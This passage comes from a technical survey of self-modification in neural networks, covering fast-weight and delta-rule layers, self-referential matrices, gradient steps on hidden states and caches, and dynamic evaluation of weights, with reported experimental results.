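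Training makes these local corrections useful. Developers run the delta steps in the forward pass and backpropagate the next-token loss through them to adjust the slow weights that produce k, v, α and β. After enough training, reducing the local error tends to improve later predictions. The layer keeps taking the same kind of step after deployment, but there is no longer any check on whether the step helps.

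Delta-rule layers therefore meet four of the five conditions for the strict claim in a limited form. They have access to one matrix, a formula for its gradient, a way to write the change and an objective, though the objective is a fixed stand-in for the model's real one. It is less clear whether they meet the fifth condition, choice. The designers fixed the loss and the memory it applies to, but the layer computes β from the token, and a β near zero leaves the memory almost unchanged.

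Some designs replace S with a small neural network, usually an MLP, and train it on pairs of keys and values. This needs a backward pass only through the inner network, so the designer can still build it into the layer. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) treats Gated DeltaNet and these methods as the same kind of online learning, with a linear memory in Gated DeltaNet and a nonlinear memory in the others. The nonlinear memory is harder to run efficiently, because the layer has to update token by token or in chunks, and small chunks often use less than 5% of a GPU's arithmetic capacity.

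### Gradient ascent works about as well

If these inner steps work by storing keys and values, a closer fit to them should improve performance and a worse fit should reduce it. In *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) tested both predictions on models with nonlinear memories and found that neither held.

Liu and colleagues first took trained models and increased the number of inner gradient steps at inference. The inner loss usually fell, but the models got worse at their tasks. This is fairly weak evidence against storage, because any network is likely to perform worse when one of its parts behaves differently than it did in training. The second experiment avoids that problem because they retrained the models from scratch with the sign of the inner update reversed, so that each step increased the inner loss. A language model's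 perplexity, a measure of prediction error, improved slightly from 16.43 to 16.19, and an image classifier's accuracy rose from 79.34% to 79.61%.

The explanation starts from the last layer of the inner network, a matrix W. When the network's input is k, the activations entering W are φ(k). A gradient step adds φ(k)ᵀg to W, where g is the output error signal times the step size. When the network later receives a query q, this addition contributes g times the dot product of φ(q) and φ(k) to the output, although φ may have changed slightly by then. This is linear attention, with φ(k) as the key and g as the value. Reversing the gradient changes g to −g, and the surrounding slow weights can learn to compensate.

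Most of the method's components were also unnecessary. Updating only W improved perplexity to 15.93. Removing everything else that distinguished the method from plain linear attention raised perplexity to 16.80, only about 0.4 worse than the original design.

These results have less bearing on the delta rule than the paper's title might suggest. Both families of models in the experiments used the loss −f(k)·v, where f(k) is the inner network's output. Flipping the sign of that gradient is the same as replacing v with −v, so it's not very surprising that training could adapt to the change. With squared error, the gradient also depends on what the memory currently returns. In the earlier example, gradient ascent from S = (0, 0) would give −2 and then −5, moving further from the target of 4 each time. Ascent with v replaced by −v would give 2 and then 5, whereas descent gives 2 and then 3. A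 network might still learn to use such a memory, but the experiments did not test this. The analysis also excludes systems like Tandon and colleagues', whose inner loss is the model's own next-token loss.

An update can be both a gradient step and linear attention, since the two names describe the same arithmetic. But the ascent experiment undermines the inference that a layer must be learning something useful because it takes gradient steps. In those models, outer training made the steps useful, and it could do so with either gradient ascent or descent.

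### Matrices that generate their own updates

In a delta-rule layer, fixed slow weights determine what the layer writes into the fast weights. In 1993, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed removing this division with a self-referential weight matrix, which can change all of its own entries. Every weight in his network had a binary address, and special output units could read or overwrite the weight at a chosen address. *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself* (Irie, Schlag and colleagues, 2022) replaced the addresses with the delta rule.

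Their matrix W multiplies the input and produces four things: an output y, a key k, a query q and a learning rate β. The layer then feeds both k and q back through W. What W returns for q becomes the target for what it should return for k:

W ← W + σ(β)(Wφ(q) − Wφ(k))φ(k)ᵀ

Here φ is a softmax and σ maps β to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose one entry of W's output is 2 for the key and 5 for the query, φ(k) has length 1, and the learning rate σ(β) is 0.5. After the update, that entry for the key is 3.5. The changed W then processes the next token, producing different keys, queries and learning rates than the old W would have. Ordinary training sets only the initial values of W.

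Irie and colleagues tested the self-referential matrix in three settings and compared it with DeltaNet, the ungated delta-rule network with fixed slow weights. The two were about equal on the standard task of classifying images from one or five examples per class. On the Mini-ImageNet dataset, both scored 47.0% with one example, and with five the matrix scored 61.4% and DeltaNet 62.7%. The second test switched from handwritten characters to photographs partway through a sequence, without warning, and the matrix did better on the photographs, with 53.3% against 50.4%. In the third, one agent learned six video games and then played new levels. The agent scored 20.0 with the matrix, 18.6 with DeltaNet, and 15.3 with the matrix's self-modification disabled. The difference from DeltaNet is smaller than the spread between runs, about 1.8 points, so only the comparison with the disabled version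 is convincing. When Irie and colleagues reset the weight changes at regular intervals, the score dropped to 16.1.

These networks were small, with about a million weights in the game experiments, and none of the three tests involved language. They come closer to meeting the condition of choice than delta-rule layers do, because the matrix determines the target and step size as well as the key. But the objective is weaker. The step is a gradient step on the squared difference between W's outputs for k and q, with the output for q held fixed, and reducing that difference is useful only if W produced a good query. Irie and colleagues acknowledge that the self-modifications are not guaranteed to preserve the objective the network was trained for.

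A matrix also may not gain anything in principle by rewriting itself. A layer with N activations has about N² weights, so it can't specify a separate new value for each weight in one step. In *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning*, Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022) show that any such network has to reuse some numbers across weight updates, which the delta rule does by multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of another. They also show that an ordinary network with fixed weights and enough memory can do anything a self-referential network can, by storing that network's changing weights in memory and computing the updates from there. If ordinary training sets the starting values in both cases, self-modification may make some behaviours easier to learn, but it doesn't make new ones possible.

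Kirsch and Schmidhuber see more use for self-reference when there is no outer training. They started from random matrices, let each one modify itself while it performed a task, and gave more running time to the versions that scored better. On a pole-balancing task, this method improved faster than selecting among random changes, although the best policy kept the pole up for only about 100 steps. On a choice between two slot machines, random changes worked equally well.

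### Nested Learning and Hope

The Google paper *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea of fast and slow weights to whole models. It describes a model as a set of nested learning processes that update at different rates. On this view, a deployed transformer has only the two extremes, because attention adjusts to every token and the MLP blocks never change. The paper treats pretraining as the slowest level, with the whole training set as its context.

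The proposed continuum memory system fills the range between the extremes with a chain of MLP blocks that update at different intervals. One block might update every 500 tokens and another every 50,000. A block's weights stay fixed during its interval, so the model can process those tokens in parallel, and a single update at the end applies the accumulated gradients. This should reduce forgetting because information overwritten in a fast block may survive in a slower one. Developers can initialize the blocks from a pretrained transformer's MLPs, and a very small learning rate would then leave the original model nearly unchanged.

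Behrouz and colleagues' Hope architecture combines the continuum with a self-modifying memory derived from Irie and colleagues' matrix. *VisionHOPE* (2026), which adapts Hope for images, describes the self-modifying part as five coupled memories. One stores content, two generate keys and values, and two control the learning rate and how much the memory retains. The content and the rule for learning it therefore change together as the model processes its input.

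Behrouz and colleagues call Hope's results "promising" in language modelling, learning new knowledge, few-shot generalisation, continual learning and reasoning over long texts. They present the designs as proofs of concept, and Hope's self-modifying part does not transfer easily to every kind of data. *VisionHOPE* reports that unconstrained updates hindered stability in vision models, which needed a scheme to control the step size. The key (3, 0) raised the same problem, but it is harder here because the memory that sets the step size is itself changing.

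The slower blocks in Hope are closer to the strict claim in one respect. Their loss can be the next-token loss of the whole model, so an update can depend on whether the model predicted correctly. But the gradient then has no short formula inside one layer, so the error has to be backpropagated from the output, as in ordinary training, on a schedule the designers set.

Behrouz and colleagues also argue that a learning module has no real boundary between training and use. But the memory in most such models is still lost when the context ends, a point they also make by classifying test-time training as a form of in-context learning.

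### In-context learning as gradient descent

If a linear-attention layer can take gradient steps, perhaps ordinary transformers do so whenever they learn a task from examples in the prompt. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald et al., 2023) makes the best-known case for this.

Suppose that a prompt contains two examples of doubling, 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, and asks about 3. A linear model predicts w·x and starts at w = 0. The gradient of its squared error, summed over both examples, is −(2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = −10. One step of size 0.2 gives w = 2, and the prediction for 3 is 6. Linear attention reaches the same number without ever writing down w. It uses the inputs 1 and 2 as keys, the answers 2 and 4 as values and the input 3 as the query, and computes 0.2 × (2 × (1 × 3) + 4 × (2 × 3)) = 6. More layers can carry out more steps. (We chose the step size of 0.2 so that one step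 would be enough. With 0.1 the prediction would be 3.)

Von Oswald and colleagues found that small transformers trained on regression problems behaved much like this construction. Akyürek and colleagues, in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* (2022), showed that transformers can implement gradient descent on linear models, though their trained networks sometimes matched other methods, such as exact least squares, more closely. Dai and colleagues (2022) compared large language models given examples in the prompt with the same models fine-tuned on those examples, and reported similar changes in their activations.

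None of this establishes that language models trained on ordinary text learn from prompts in this way. The constructions use hand-chosen weights, and the small transformers were trained only on regression. In *Do Pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023), Shen and colleagues found that LLaMA-7B, which was trained on natural text, changed its outputs differently when given examples in the prompt than when trained on the same examples by gradient descent. The two methods also differed in how sensitive they were to the order of the examples. The doubling calculation gives the same sum in either order, whereas real models often answer differently when the examples in the prompt are reordered. Gradient descent that takes the examples one by one also depends on order, so order sensitivity rules out only the simplest version of the hypothesis.

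Deutch and colleagues (2023) re-examined the similarity in activations. Untrained networks with random weights scored about as well on it, even though they can't learn from prompts, so the measure is weak evidence about the mechanism. The researchers also pointed out that the gradient for a low layer depends on all the layers above it. In a forward pass, a low layer finishes before the higher ones begin, so its activations cannot reflect such a gradient.

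That last objection seems the strongest one to the idea that a prompt fine-tunes the model itself. It doesn't rule out that some layers run gradient descent on a small inner model, which they could do entirely within the forward pass.

### Training a smaller model inside a larger one

An inner model can be more complex than w·x. *Trainable Transformer in Transformer* (Panigrahi, Malladi and colleagues, 2023) describes a network, TinT, that trains a complete language model during its own forward pass. TinT has just under 2 billion weights and simulates the fine-tuning of a model with 125 million. Earlier designs would have needed trillions of weights to train a much simpler model.

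TinT runs the inner model on part of the input, computes a loss and its gradient, updates the inner weights, and then uses the updated model to predict the rest of the input. Each stage is a group of ordinary transformer layers. TinT stores the inner weights as activations in extra token positions ahead of the text, because a network can't change its own weights during inference. To multiply a row of inner weights by an input, TinT's attention takes the dot product of the position holding that row and the current token.

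An exact gradient would have made the simulator orders of magnitude larger, so Panigrahi and colleagues approximated it. In attention, they ignored the part of the gradient that passes through the attention scores and updated only the weights that produce values. For layer normalisation, which rescales activations, they estimated the slope by changing the input slightly and measuring the change in output.

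The approximate gradient worked about as well as ordinary fine-tuning. Training GPT-2 as the inner model on the first 30% of each text lowered its perplexity on the rest from 25.6 to 25.1, compared with 24.9 for ordinary fine-tuning. With OPT-125M as the inner model and 32 examples for each of seven classification tasks, average accuracy rose from 50.5% to 76.4%, compared with 74.6% for ordinary fine-tuning. OPT-1.3B, a conventional model of roughly TinT's size, reached 75.3% with the same examples in its prompt.

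TinT shows what a transformer could do, but Panigrahi and colleagues built it by hand, so it isn't evidence that existing transformers have learned to do the same. To compute the loss, a position needs access to the token that follows it, so TinT lets the training part of its input attend forwards as well as backwards, whereas chatbots normally attend only backwards. Even so, Panigrahi and colleagues worry that large models might train inner models on whatever users give them, including harmful text, which would make the large models' behaviour harder to restrict.

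A model cannot use this method to train a full copy of itself. In the version Panigrahi and colleagues tested, the simulator's hidden states are four times as wide as the inner model's, so the inner model has to be narrower than the simulator. A different setting would allow a narrower simulator in exchange for more token positions, but the simulator would still need more layers than the inner model. It has to run the inner model forwards, then backwards, then forwards again with the new weights. Even if each inner layer took only one simulator layer per run, an 80-layer model could simulate at most 26 inner layers. Every further gradient step makes the simulator deeper, which is why Panigrahi and colleagues stopped at three steps.

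Storage would also be difficult. Suppose an 80-layer model with hidden states of 8,192 numbers had to hold a copy of 70 billion weights in its activations. Each token position provides about 655,000 numbers across all the layers, so the copy would fill around 107,000 positions before the conversation began. The model also has no built-in way to read its own weight matrices into its activations.

Generating text gets around the limit on depth, because each new token adds a forward pass that can continue the calculation. In principle, a model with its own weights in its context could write out the backward pass. Even if it completed the 420 billion operations per token, it would produce only a description of an update, which outside software would have to apply.

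## Gradient steps on activations and stored context, with weights frozen

The most literal form of gradient-based self-modification applies the step on h from the small network to a real language model. While the model is running, software computes the gradient of a loss with respect to a hidden state and sets h ← h − η∇ₕL, leaving the weights unchanged. Researchers have done this since at least 2019, with losses based on anything from a list of words to the model's own evaluation of its answer. The choice of loss has mattered more than the gradient calculation. In several experiments, making repeated attempts and keeping the best result contributed as much as the direction of the gradient.

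### One cycle of the update

Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, steered the open model GPT-2 towards a topic or sentiment by changing its key-value cache. Suppose the model has written "The potato" and the user wants a text about science. The software then goes through a cycle for every new token:

1. Forward pass. The model processes the latest token and produces next-token probabilities.
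2. Loss. The software adds up the probabilities of the words on a list of science terms. If they total 0.04, the loss is −log 0.04, or about 3.2.
3. Backward pass. The software computes the gradient for the cached keys and values, treating the weights as constants.
4. Write. The software adds a small correction to the cache, the only route by which earlier tokens affect later ones. It repeats the gradient step 3 to 10 times.
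5. Continue. The model processes the latest token again with the corrected cache, and the software samples the next token from the new probabilities.

Human raters judged 11.1% of GPT-2's unmodified passages to be on the requested topic, compared with 46.9% after gradient steps. Generating several unmodified passages and keeping the one with the best score reached only 15.8%. The gradient steps also made related words that were not on the list more likely.

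For sentiment, Dathathri and colleagues replaced the word list with a small classifier trained on film reviews. The classifier needs the next token as input, but sampling one would break the chain of derivatives, so the software feeds in an average of all the tokens' input vectors, weighted by their probabilities. The resulting gradient is usable but biased, since the model normally receives one token at a time.

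Gradient steps raised the share of passages with the right sentiment from 19.3% to 39.6%. Picking the best of several ordinary samples did slightly better, at 41.5%, and combining the two methods reached 73.7%. The gradient helped more with topics because GPT-2 rarely writes about a given topic by chance, so there are few good samples to pick from. Positive and negative passages are much more common.

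### Learning from text the model has just read

Existing text provides its own targets for gradient steps, so nobody has to supply a word list or a classifier. In the sentence "The old man the boat", for example, "man" is a verb. A left-to-right model computes its hidden state for "man" before it reaches "the boat", and normally never revises it. A gradient step can revise it, because the loss on the later words depends on the stored state for "man". *Making the Most of your Model* (2024), a thesis, describes this as adding bidirectional information flow to a model trained to attend only backwards.

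*Recoding latent sentence representations* (Ulmer, 2019) tested the idea on an LSTM, an older type of network that carries a running state from word to word instead of keeping a cache. The method took a gradient step on this state after every word, in both training and testing. Ulmer scored the prediction the network made before each step, because a prediction recomputed afterwards would already contain information about the answer. On a standard corpus of American English, the best version had a perplexity of 125.33, against 126.60 for an ordinary LSTM, a difference that was not statistically significant.

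Ulmer also tested using the network's uncertainty about the next word as the loss, which requires no target. Reducing this loss makes the network more confident whether or not it is right. The best of these versions raised perplexity to 138, and all of them ran at least six times slower than the ordinary LSTM.

Transformers gave better results. *Reconsidering the Past* (Yoshida and Gimpel, 2021) ran the model on 25 tokens at a time and backpropagated the loss into the cached states. The next 25 tokens then attended to the updated cache. On Wikipedia articles, perplexity fell from 22.4 to 21.7 for Transformer-XL and from 20.7 to 20.3 for GPT-2. Transformer-XL, which had been trained on Wikipedia articles, improved much more on books, from 164.2 to 145.7. GPT-2 did not improve on the test set of the same books.

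The corrections helped more when the prompt contained examples of a task. Given eight labelled film reviews, a larger GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights classified the sentiment of new ones correctly 58.4% of the time, not far above chance. Gradient steps on the cache raised this to 70.2%. They also raised accuracy at sorting news into four categories from 63.3% to 68.5% with eight examples, but lowered it slightly with two or four.

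Yoshida and Gimpel compared the cache method with dynamic evaluation, which takes gradient steps on the weights as the model reads. With eight examples, the cache method took 6.6 seconds per review and dynamic evaluation took 30.6. Part of the gap came from restoring the original weights after each review. On a smaller GPT-2, without the extra copying, the times were 1.0 and 3.3 seconds. The cache method's optimiser needed about 1.3 GB of memory for a full context, while the weights and optimiser for dynamic evaluation needed more than 18 GB. The cache method can also update many users' caches in the same batch, because each cache belongs to one conversation.

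When Yoshida and Gimpel corrected only the most recent 25 tokens, GPT-2's perplexity on a validation set of books was 23.6, compared with 25.1 when they corrected the whole cache. It is therefore unclear whether the method works by revising the distant past, as the example of "The old man the boat" might suggest. Early experiments on Wikipedia articles did not show the same advantage for correcting only recent tokens.

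### Writing a text into a few vectors

Minimizing a next-token loss can also store a text in compressed form. In *GradMem*, the software places a few memory vectors in front of a text and takes gradient steps on them so that the model can reproduce the text from them. The software then removes the text, and the model answers questions using only the vectors.

The main test used lists of key-value pairs, with two characters in each key and each value. With 96 pairs and eight memory vectors, the model returned the right value 32.6% of the time after one gradient step and 88.4% after five. A comparable model that wrote its eight vectors in a forward pass scored 12.9%, and a transformer that kept its full cache scored 98.8%. Gradient steps probably do better than the forward pass because the loss is largest for pairs that the vectors do not yet reproduce, so each step mainly corrects those pairs.

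This performance depends on earlier training, which adjusts both the weights and the starting values of the memory vectors by backpropagating through the gradient steps. The weights are frozen only at test time. Without this training, accuracy after one or two steps was at most 46.7% for every list length the researchers reported. Earlier work compressed about 1,500 tokens into a single vector without preparing the model this way, but it took up to tens of thousands of updates.

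Results on ordinary language were mixed. On questions about short extracts from Wikipedia, GradMem answered 38.1% correctly with one step and 54.9% with more, compared with 42.6% for forward-pass writing and 64.2% for GPT-2 with the text in view. On one set of questions that required combining several sentences of a story, GradMem scored 80.0% and forward-pass writing scored 87.9%. Extra gradient steps did not help there. A model that can reproduce a text can't necessarily use it easily to answer questions. The gradient steps also take longer than a single forward pass, so they save computation only if enough questions reuse the same memory.

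### The model's own judgment as the loss

When a model writes something new, there is no next token to serve as a target. *Self-Control of LLM Behaviors by Compressing Suffix Gradient into Prefix Controller* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the model's own assessment instead. After the model answers a prompt, the software appends a question such as "Your response was happy. Yes or No?" and calculates a score from the probabilities of the two replies. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.2 and "No" 0.6, the score is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25.

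A backward pass computes how the score changes with the prompt's cached keys and values. The software moves the keys and values in the direction that raises the score, samples several new answers, keeps the one with the highest score and repeats. It also tries different step sizes to find one that improves the score.

A weakness of this loss is that the model uses the same cache to write the answer and to judge it. The backward pass holds the answer fixed and computes which changes to the cache would have made "Yes" more likely. Some of those changes may lead to happier answers, but others may only make the model more likely to call any answer happy. Telling the two apart requires an outside measure.

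Cai and colleagues had such measures. According to a separate toxicity classifier, the method reduced the average toxicity of Llama-2-7B's completions from 0.440 to 0.285. When the prompt encouraged the model to reveal people's email addresses, the number of correct addresses it gave fell from 58 to 0. So the steps changed the answers and not only the judgment. But for happiness, asking for it in the system prompt worked better than the method. The prompt lowered the score from 4.60 to 1.73, where lower is better, while the method lowered it to 3.99.

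An experiment with random vectors casts doubt on how much the gradient contributed. Cai and colleagues replaced the gradient with a random vector but still searched for the step size that gave the best score. Llama-2's toxicity fell to 0.264, lower than with the real gradient. For Mistral-7B, the gradient did slightly better, at 0.282 against 0.296 for the random vector. Many changes to the cache seem able to reduce toxicity, and the search seems able to find one without using the gradient. The experiment covered only toxicity, so the gradient may matter more for behaviours that are harder to reach by chance.

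Controlling an answer this way took 54.6 seconds, compared with 5.8 for an ordinary answer. To avoid the delay, Cai and colleagues trained a small set of prefix vectors to reproduce the corrected activations. Adding this prefix to new prompts took almost no extra time and reduced Llama-2's toxicity to 0.314. Unlike the original corrections, the prefix remains available after the conversation ends, so a temporary change to activations can become a permanent addition to the model.

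### Searching for an answer to one problem

LatentSeek, the method in *Seek in the Dark*, also relies on the model's evaluation of its own output, but keeps that evaluation separate from the update. The model writes a solution to a mathematics problem and then scores it between −1 and 0. If the score is too low, the software adjusts the final hidden states for roughly the first fifth of the solution and converts them into tokens. The model then writes the rest and scores the new solution. The cycle usually stops after at most ten updates.

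The policy-gradient rule uses the score to update the hidden states. Suppose a hidden state z gives token A a probability of 0.6 and token B 0.4, and the model wrote A. The gradient of log P(A) is 0.4 × (W_A − W_B), where W_A and W_B are the output layer's weight vectors for the two tokens. A score of −1 reverses the gradient, so the update moves z away from A and towards B. A score of −0.1 also reverses it but makes it a tenth as large. Because no score is above zero, every update moves the hidden states away from the tokens the model has just written, and the output layer determines which alternatives become more likely. LatentSeek always takes the most probable token, so the text changes only when an alternative becomes more probable than the original.

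*Seek in the Dark* tested five models with up to 14 billion weights. The table gives their average accuracy with two prompts, one asking for the answer in a box and the other for JSON, a structured format. In "best of several", the model wrote about as many solutions as LatentSeek made updates, then kept the one it rated highest.

| Test and prompt | One ordinary solution | Best of several | LatentSeek |
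|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, boxed answer | 73.4% | 80.5% | 83.3% |
| GSM8K, JSON | 61.6% | 62.0% | 77.2% |
| MATH-500, boxed answer | 60.8% | 61.2% | 64.6% |
| MATH-500, JSON | 45.8% | 47.1% | 51.0% |

LatentSeek beats repeated sampling by about three or four points in three of the four cases. In the fourth, GSM8K with JSON, it leads by 15 points, but formatting may account for much of this. The smallest model solved 68.1% of the same problems with the boxed prompt but only 15.3% with JSON, so it had trouble with the format, and some runs included an extra reward for correct formatting. For Llama-3.1-8B, worked examples in the prompt gave 83.4% on GSM8K, almost the same as LatentSeek's 83.7%. On the harder MATH-500 problems, however, LatentSeek scored 54.6% and the worked examples 42.5%.

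Two baselines show that LatentSeek needs its score, but neither separates the benefit of the gradient's direction from the benefit of choosing when to stop. The first added random noise to the hidden states. This did not help, so the paper argues that gradient guidance is essential, but the baseline made only one random change, whereas LatentSeek could try again until an answer scored well. The second baseline gave every answer a score of −1, which reduced accuracy on GSM8K with JSON from 77.2% to 63.0% but also removed the signal to stop at a good answer.

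LatentSeek averaged 0.6 to 1.4 updates per problem across the four cases, since many first solutions already scored well enough. Computing the gradient takes little work because it passes only through the output layer. Most of the extra work comes from writing and scoring each new solution.

The model's judgment was correct about 83% of the time on GSM8K. When the researchers replaced this judgment with a scorer that knew the answer, average accuracy rose from 80.2% to 90.2% on GSM8K and from 57.8% to 75.5% on MATH-500. A deployed model would not have such a scorer, and this one let the search continue until it found the correct answer by chance. The scorer gave every wrong answer the same score, so the paper describes the search as "close to blind exploration".

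### Activations the later layers have never seen

During training, each layer receives only activations that the layers below it can produce from text. A gradient step can create activations that no text would produce. As Yoshida and Gimpel point out, the updated hidden states no longer follow the computation that the network's architecture defines. The layers above still produce an output, but training did not ensure that it would be sensible.

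The number of dimensions makes this easy to do by accident. Suppose a hidden state has 8,192 numbers, and changing any one of them affects the loss at a rate of 0.01. Moving each number by 0.05 in the helpful direction then reduces the loss by about 8,192 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 4.1. If the directions were random, the changes would mostly cancel, and the loss would typically change by about 0.05. So a gradient step can transform the output through thousands of small, coordinated changes that each look harmless alone. Image researchers use the same principle to make classifiers mislabel pictures by altering them in ways that people barely notice.

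In Ulmer's experiments, perplexity rose sharply with step size, from 125 at a step size of 5 to 171 at 10 and 235 at 25. Letting the network learn or predict its own step sizes did not improve on the best fixed value.

Dathathri and colleagues found that unrestricted steps soon produced unrealistic text that satisfied the classifier. They scaled the gradient to limit its size and penalized moving the next-token probabilities away from those of the original model. When sampling, they also blended the two sets of probabilities by multiplying the modified probability, raised to a power such as 0.8, by the original raised to 0.2. If a step raises a nonsensical token from 0.0001 to 0.5 and lowers a sensible one from 0.9999 to 0.5, blending reduces the nonsensical token's probability to about 0.14. These measures don't remove the problem entirely. In the sentiment experiment, gradient steps alone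 reduced human fluency ratings from 3.54 to 2.79 out of 5.

The step-size search that Cai and colleagues use gives less protection because it checks only that the score improves, and strange activations can also score well. LatentSeek turns altered activations into tokens instead of passing them to other layers, but the resulting text contains strange phrases such as "total downloads of downloads", even in some solutions that reach the right answer. Adjusting only part of the solution limits this problem, which matters because the model's judgment becomes less reliable when too much of the text is incoherent.

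GradMem addresses the cause by training the model to use vectors produced by gradient steps. But this works reliably only for the kind of update used in training. On lists of 64 pairs, a model trained with two steps improved from 72.8% to 89.9% when it took five steps at test time, while a model trained with one step fell from 58.6% to 53.1%.

### Who decides on the update

All of these systems compute a real gradient and write the result into the state of a running model, so no technical barrier prevents this. They differ in what the loss measures and where it comes from.

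| Method | What the loss or score measures | What the step changes |
|---|---|---|
| Dathathri and colleagues | Listed words, or a classifier's output | Cached keys and values |
| Ulmer | The actual next word, or uncertainty | An LSTM's running state |
| Yoshida and Gimpel | The text just read | Cached states |
| *GradMem* | Reproduction of the context | Memory vectors |
| Cai and colleagues | The model's "Yes" or "No" | The prompt's cached keys and values |
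| *Seek in the Dark* | The model's score for its solution | Final hidden states |

The last two rows come closest to the strict claim because the model contributes to the objective. But a person wrote the question that the model answers about its own output, and a program prompts the model with that question regardless of whether an update would be useful to it. The program also determines everything else about the update.

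Letting the model make part of this choice would take little new engineering. The objective that Cai and colleagues use is a sentence in ordinary language, so a model could write its own, pass it to the same program through a tool call, and decide when to make that call. However, it would still have no direct way to check whether the step had improved its answers or only made it rate them more highly.

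## Gradient steps on weights while the model reads

Software can also use gradients of the next-token loss to update a model's weights as it reads, which trains the model on the document. If the model wasn't trained in advance to benefit from these updates, they improve its predictions of the rest of the text but don't help it look up facts stated earlier. Newer systems include that training, and some recall more. In all of them, engineers decide when and how the weights change.

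### Dynamic evaluation

Dynamic evaluation is the oldest version of this method. After the model predicts each token, the software computes the loss ℓ on the actual token and takes an ordinary training step, W ← W − η∇ℓ(W). Most implementations instead take one step per chunk of tokens, which is faster and less erratic.

This could help a model read a novel about whaling, for example. The model might give "harpoon" a probability of 0.001 the first time it appears, because the word is rare in ordinary text. The gradient step raises that probability in similar contexts later in the book. Attention could pick up the same pattern from the earlier pages, but only while those pages remain in the context window.

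Mikolov and colleagues pioneered the technique. Krause and colleagues developed it further in 2018 and applied it to a transformer in 2019. According to Saka, their method reduced perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles from 18.3 to 16.4. Saka also describes a 2024 study by Rannen-Triki and colleagues, in which models with a context of 512 tokens and regular updates predicted books about as well as frozen models with a context of 2,048.

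### Updating current models without preparation

Saka's October 2026 preprint tests the same idea on current open models not trained for it. After every 128 tokens, the software took one plain gradient step, changing only the last matrix of each MLP in the top quarter of the layers. The model could attend to the previous 2,048 tokens, and the software restored its original weights at the start of each document.

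The table shows the results on books of 32,000 tokens, at the best learning rate found for each model. Loss is measured in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. A reduction of 0.216 nats means the model gave the actual next token a probability about 24% higher, on a geometric average.

| Model | Attention | Books | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Softmax | 98 | 0.216 nats (7%) |
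| Qwen3-4B | Softmax | 20 | 0.227 nats (8%) |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Softmax | 20 | 0.145 nats (5%) |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Mostly delta-rule layers | 20 | 0.012 nats (0.5%) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Mostly delta-rule layers | 10 | 0.019 nats (0.8%) |

Qwen3-1.7B improved on all 98 books, by between 0.142 and 0.396 nats. The updates reduced the average loss from 3.11 to 2.98 in the first tenth of a book and from 3.10 to 2.86 in the last tenth, so the gain in the first tenth was about half the gain in the last. Court opinions gave similar results, with a gain on all 100 documents.

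Saka also let the frozen Qwen3-1.7B attend to all 32,000 tokens. Its loss was 3.091, almost the same as the 3.093 it had with 2,048 tokens, while gradient steps with the short window lowered the loss to 2.922. The updates may have beaten long context mainly because a small model uses distant text poorly. In Tandon and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, models trained on long books predicted better when they could attend to the whole context.

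The hybrid models, in which three of every four layers are delta-rule layers, hardly gained. Saka's explanation is that these layers already adapt to the document, so a further gradient step has little to add. This is plausible but unproven. Saka reprocesses the 2,048-token window for each chunk, so the memory in the delta-rule layers would seem to cover only those tokens, the same text that the softmax models can attend to. For Saka's explanation to hold, the delta-rule layers would have to extract from the window most of what the gradient steps extract from the whole book. Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 are also separate releases and may differ in more than their attention.

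Diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right, gained more from the updates. Training loss fell by 8% in an 8-billion-weight model and by 17–20% in a 26-billion-weight model. The learning rate that suited the Qwen3 models made the smaller diffusion model diverge on its first book, where its loss rose from 9.3 to 41.6. Saka therefore lowered the rate and limited the size of each step.

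The change in loss depends on which layers the software updates. In Qwen3-1.7B, updating the top quarter of the layers reduced the loss by 0.219 nats over 20 books, and updating a middle quarter reduced it by 0.182. Updating the bottom quarter slightly increased the loss. Taking four steps per chunk instead of one reduced the gain to 0.183.

The updates multiplied running time by 1.34 to 1.49. This roughly matches the expected increase from a backward pass that stops after a quarter of the layers, which adds at most about N operations to the forward pass's 2N. The ratio may not hold for a commercial service, because a serving engine with a cache would not reprocess 2,048 tokens for each new chunk.

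### Better predictions, but no retrieval

If the updates stored the content of a document, they should help the model answer questions about parts it can no longer attend to. Saka tested this by giving each model the same questions under three conditions. In the first, the frozen model had the whole document in its context. In the second, it had only the end of the document. In the third, the software updated the weights on the whole document, and the model then answered with only the end in its context.

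| Test | Model | Whole document | End only | End only, after updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RULER, 4,000 tokens | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.87 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| RULER, 4,000 tokens | Qwen3-4B | 0.84 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| BABILong, 16,000 tokens | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| BABILong, 16,000 tokens | Qwen3-4B | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

RULER is a set of tests that hide facts in long texts, and BABILong hides the facts of a short story among unrelated passages. The updates recovered essentially nothing on either. The result for Qwen3-4B is more informative than the one for the 27-billion-weight model, which is a hybrid that hardly adapts to begin with. Qwen3-4B's loss on books fell by 8%, but it still could not retrieve the hidden facts.

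Results on legal documents and other long texts were much the same. The one apparent exception was a 5-point recovery on LongBench-v2, a question-answering test, but it shrank to 1.3 points when Saka increased the number of questions from 60 to 149.

The difference between prediction and retrieval arises because the gradient sums contributions from every token in a chunk. In a text about whaling, every chunk pushes the weights towards the same vocabulary and style. A four-token door code makes up less than 1% of a 512-token chunk, the size Saka used for these tests, and may appear in only one chunk. There is also no particular reason for a single small step to connect the code with a question asked about it later.

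### Writing a fact and writing a conclusion

Repeated training on a fact can store it in the weights. After one gradient step on a sentence stating a new fact, Qwen3-4B correctly answered a rephrased question about it 3% of the time, the same as before the step. After 20 passes at a higher learning rate, it answered the original wording correctly every time and the rephrased question half the time. When Saka wrote 30 facts in a row, the model correctly answered rephrased questions about only 23% of them, so later facts seem to have interfered with earlier ones.

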